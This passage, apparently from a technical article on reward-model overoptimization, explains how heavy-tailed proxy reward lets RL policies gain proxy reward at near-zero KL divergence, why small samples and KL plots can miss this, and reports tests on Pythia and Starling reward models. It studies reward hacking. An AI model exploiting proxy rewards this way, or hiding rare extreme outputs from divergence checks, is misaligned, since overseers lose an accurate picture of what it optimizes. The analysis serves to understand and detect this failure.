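All the upper bounds on proxy reward in terms of K depend on the proxy reward not being heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π₀, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and K arbitrarily close to zero.

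The construction raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to a small share c/t and lowers the rest in proportion. The high-scoring responses then contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/p), where p is their original total probability. Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

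For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1. In the rows below, the threshold and the gain increase together.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, π₀ | Probability above t, π | Proxy gain | K (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 | 10¹² |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.01% | 150,000 | 0.005 | 10¹⁹ |

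The gain grows while K shrinks, and only χ² shows how extreme the policies have become. For any reward with finite variance σ², the proxy gain can't exceed σ√χ², so a large gain requires a large χ². If the true reward has light tails, its average can't move far when K is small, so these policies gain essentially no true reward. The last policy would be almost at the origin of a KL plot but far to the right on a proxy axis. A sample of 1,000 responses would probably contain none of the extreme ones, so the experimenter might not see the proxy gain at all.

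These policies exist, but RL may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, K and the proxy reward would more likely grow together. They consider a run with a cap on K more dangerous, because the policy can keep gaining proxy reward by making its rare extreme responses more extreme.

Heavy-tailed reward error can also undermine best-of-n. A similar failure occurs when selecting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of the true reward, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to π₀'s average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy reward is then almost always due to a huge error.

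Light-tailed, independent error gives the opposite result: as the KL penalty weakens, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to e^(proxy reward/λ), where λ is the penalty strength. If the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, this factor splits in two, and the true reward rises exactly as it would without the error. If both parts are normal, the true reward rises in proportion to d and never peaks. The theorem is too broad as stated, because the paper's definition of light tails includes exponential tails, for which there is no optimal policy once the penalty is weak enough. This problem doesn't arise with tails as thin as the normal distribution's.

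To find out which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic reference policy.

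An adversarial attack on Starling also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.026 in reward. This is strong evidence that this sequence can't raise the reward much at a small KL divergence, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The sample of 16,000 texts is also too small to measure events much rarer than one in 16,000, which corresponds to about 10 nats of selection.

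If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the theory predicts no overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the error isn't independent of the true reward. In their example, the true reward is a standard normal variable, and the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from responses in the noisy range, so the true reward stops improving. (The paper says it approaches 0, but the limit should be 1, because responses at the top of the noisy range need the smallest error to reach a given score.) Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

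The ceiling σ√(2K), which the fourth section used to catch errors in K, can also reveal heavy tails. If K is correct, a proxy gain above the ceiling means the proxy's tail is heavier than a normal distribution's. A histogram of proxy rewards under π₀ helps confirm this, although it can't show a tail that starts beyond the sample.

### Which axis answers which question

| Question | Axis | Main caution |
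|---|---|---|
| Where does gold reward peak for one method? | K or d | Equal K can hide very different ratios π/π₀ |
| Do RL and best-of-n exploit a proxy in the same way? | Proxy reward | Needs recalibration before comparing proxies |
| How strongly does a policy select for proxy reward, whatever the proxy's scale? | Odds of winning against π₀ on proxy reward | Stops increasing once every response beats π₀'s |
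| How much compute does a gain in gold reward take? | Samples, training steps or total compute | Says little about distance from π₀ |
| When should this particular run stop? | Training steps, with K recorded alongside | Doesn't transfer to other training settings |
| How much more likely has a rare response become? | χ², Rényi divergence or a high percentile of the log-ratio | χ² takes very large samples beyond a few nats |
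| How far has an agent moved over many steps of interaction? | Divergence between the states and actions it reaches | Has to be approximated, for example with a trained classifier |
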